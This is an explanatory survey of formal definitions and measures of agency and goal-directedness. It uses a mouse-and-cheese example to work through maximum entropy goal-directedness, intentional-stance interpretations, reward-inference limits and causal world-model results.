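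The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese is still mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite its choice.

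Further interventions can distinguish goals from means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it keeps adapting, position is one of its goals.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the reinforcement learning process that produced it is.

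It is not always clear what counts as a change of policy. Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections when a variable went out of bounds. This changed its policy if the policy is the current wiring, but not if the policy includes the rule for rewiring. Abel and colleagues point out that we can regard any policy as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we count.

The definition doesn't mention utility. But Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding agents and their goals by experiment, and their proof that it works assumes every agent maximises expected utility after each intervention.

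### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure of the degree to which a system pursues a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

A clumsy agent can also have a goal, so they consider every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision, these policies choose option d with a probability p(d) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). Here β measures how reliably the policy picks better options. If there are n options and the system actually chooses d with probability π(d), then

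MEG = max over β of Σ π(d) [log p(d) − log(1/n)]

For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on its left or right and go towards it 80% of the time. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1, the best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. MEG would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went towards the cheese and zero for one that moved at random. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves MEG unchanged.

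A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say one could make the score negative in such cases.

A MEG score is harder to interpret if the system is not trying to maximise expected utility. A matching agent whose goal distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.8 achieves its goal perfectly by getting cheese 80% of the time. It still scores only 0.19, the same as a mouse that always wants cheese but fails to get it 20% of the time.

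When the utility function is unknown, the observer chooses target variables and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions to consider: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested policies in a simulated windy grid with a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the goal widened, because more policies would have done well by accident. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better. The method therefore attributed a narrower goal to the policy than the one it was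 optimal for.

The choice of target variables can also make the score meaningless. If the targets are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

### Beliefs and goals together

An observer may know neither what a system wants nor what it believes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) attributes goals and beliefs together. The observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system doesn't see. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system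 believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

Every system has at least one such interpretation. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which every other policy does worse, because any other action permanently destroys the chance of success. So we can't identify agents by looking for behaviour that only agents show. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. Comparing descriptions partly answers the challenge, since a goal that merely restates the policy predicts no better than the policy itself. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework does not yet explain why the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

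They also show how the belief we attribute depends on the goal. Suppose a player succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. The player cannot tell the rooms apart. Pressing button A brings success in X, and pressing B brings success in Y. If the player needs only one success, it should press B, which guarantees at least one. It may press B even while thinking X far more likely, because it has no use for a second success. An observer who doesn't know this goal could wrongly conclude that the player is sure of being in Y.

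### What a successful description leaves open

All of these accounts use a utility function. Orseau and colleagues include one in their descriptions of agents, Kenton and colleagues use one in their proof, and the predictions behind MEG use one too. McGregor and colleagues use the probability of success, which is the expected utility when success has a utility of 1 and failure 0.

If such a description predicts well, we learn something about the system, because the description could have failed. But as with the thermostat's hidden cost function, we don't learn that the system stores a utility function. We also don't learn that utility is the right notation, because replacing u with the corresponding goal distribution wouldn't change any prediction or MEG score.

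### Mistakes or unusual goals?

People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, so they don't always act in the way that would best get them what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the whole policy still can't work out the reward, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into that policy. For example, someone who puts on a coat may want to be warm and plan well, or want to be cold and plan badly.

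Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, since the planner could make the corresponding mistakes in those too. Nor does preferring the simplest explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the policy contain enough information to calculate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Three trivial explanations come close to this limit:

- The planner follows the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is always zero.
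- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise.

A realistic account of somebody's wishes and biases has to include more than this, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. They also point out that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an equally good explanation of about the same length. The person who wants warmth and chooses well is redescribed as one who wants cold and reliably chooses the worst option. Their simplicity argument is partly informal, because a description's length depends on the programming language, and which languages are reasonable is an open question.

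They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One might be that people usually succeed at simple tasks. This assumption would rule out the reversed explanation of the coat, but it would help less with a system whose abilities we don't know.

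### When the goal is already known

An observer who knows an agent's utility function can learn a great deal about the agent's model of the world from its behaviour. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents that respond well to a large family of interventions.

Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A hidden variable determines which one can work, and an experimenter sets the probability α that it is A. Suppose A cures 90% of patients when it can work, and B cures 60% when it can. The agent should switch from B to A when α rises past 0.4, the point where 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α). An observer who sees the switch at 0.4, and knows that the agent values all cures equally, can infer that the agent treats A as 1.5 times as effective as B.

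The proof applies this trick to many pairs of interventions, which together determine the probabilities and causal links that matter for the agent's utility. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If the agent has no regret under any intervention, the observer can recover the causal model exactly, apart from rare special cases. If its regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most roughly proportional to that regret. In simulations with a doctor and two hidden disease variables, Richens and Everitt could still identify the causal structure with high accuracy when they allowed the agent fairly large regret.

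The theorem assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the variables being modelled, and that the agent knows which intervention is in force. It doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model. A later result by Richens, Everitt and Abel, which Levine describes, covers agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. The observer again knows which goal the agent is pursuing.

The inference fails without this knowledge, because the agent would also switch at 0.4 if it thought the treatments equally effective but valued a cure by treatment A 1.5 times as much as a cure by B, perhaps because A has fewer side effects. We can therefore use the theorem to infer what a competent agent with a known goal must have learned about the world, but not to identify an unfamiliar system's goal.

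### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that any judgement about agency depends on the observer's choices, such as the system's boundary and the causal variables. They call these choices a "reference frame". For example, the experiments of Kenton and colleagues can identify the mouse as an agent only if the observer's causal model includes the cheese or something that leads to it. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that Dennett's criterion of usefulness could guide it.

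Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese, where one moves away and the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculations that allow for such reasoning quickly become too large to carry out.

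They also point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese gets the same score as one wandering at random. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and an empty maze provides none. The experimenter can put cheese in the maze and watch what the mouse does. Feeding the mouse first, or offering it a different cheese, would also narrow down what it wants, although no finite set of experiments can rule out every alternative.

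Even when answers depend on a frame, some are better than others. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen one, our measurement of a car's speed can be wrong. Similarly, once we have decided which variables to include, whether the mouse responds when the cheese moves doesn't depend on the observer.

### Looking inside

Another reply is to examine the mechanism. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's internal states can represent beliefs about hidden states of the world, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This test is stricter than fitting behaviour alone, because the internal states must also change as those beliefs should. But the observer still supplies the goal and the decision problem.

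Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internal states will identify its goal. Systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance.

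The experiment is weak evidence that the information was missing, because an observer could run each network on examples from both tasks and see which it classified correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues' finding that cells in mouse brains track progress through a task. They take this to mean that the mice need no explicit representation of the goal, but the finding also shows that internal states can carry information about what an animal is working towards.

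Combining inspection with intervention would give better evidence of a system's goal than either alone. An engineer can turn a thermostat's dial and see whether the room settles at a new temperature. In a planning agent with a separate forecast q and goal distribution g, changing q would cause mistakes that later observations could correct, whereas changing g would make the agent pursue a different goal, which later observations would not reverse. This test requires changing q and g separately, but a trained network may use the same weights for both.
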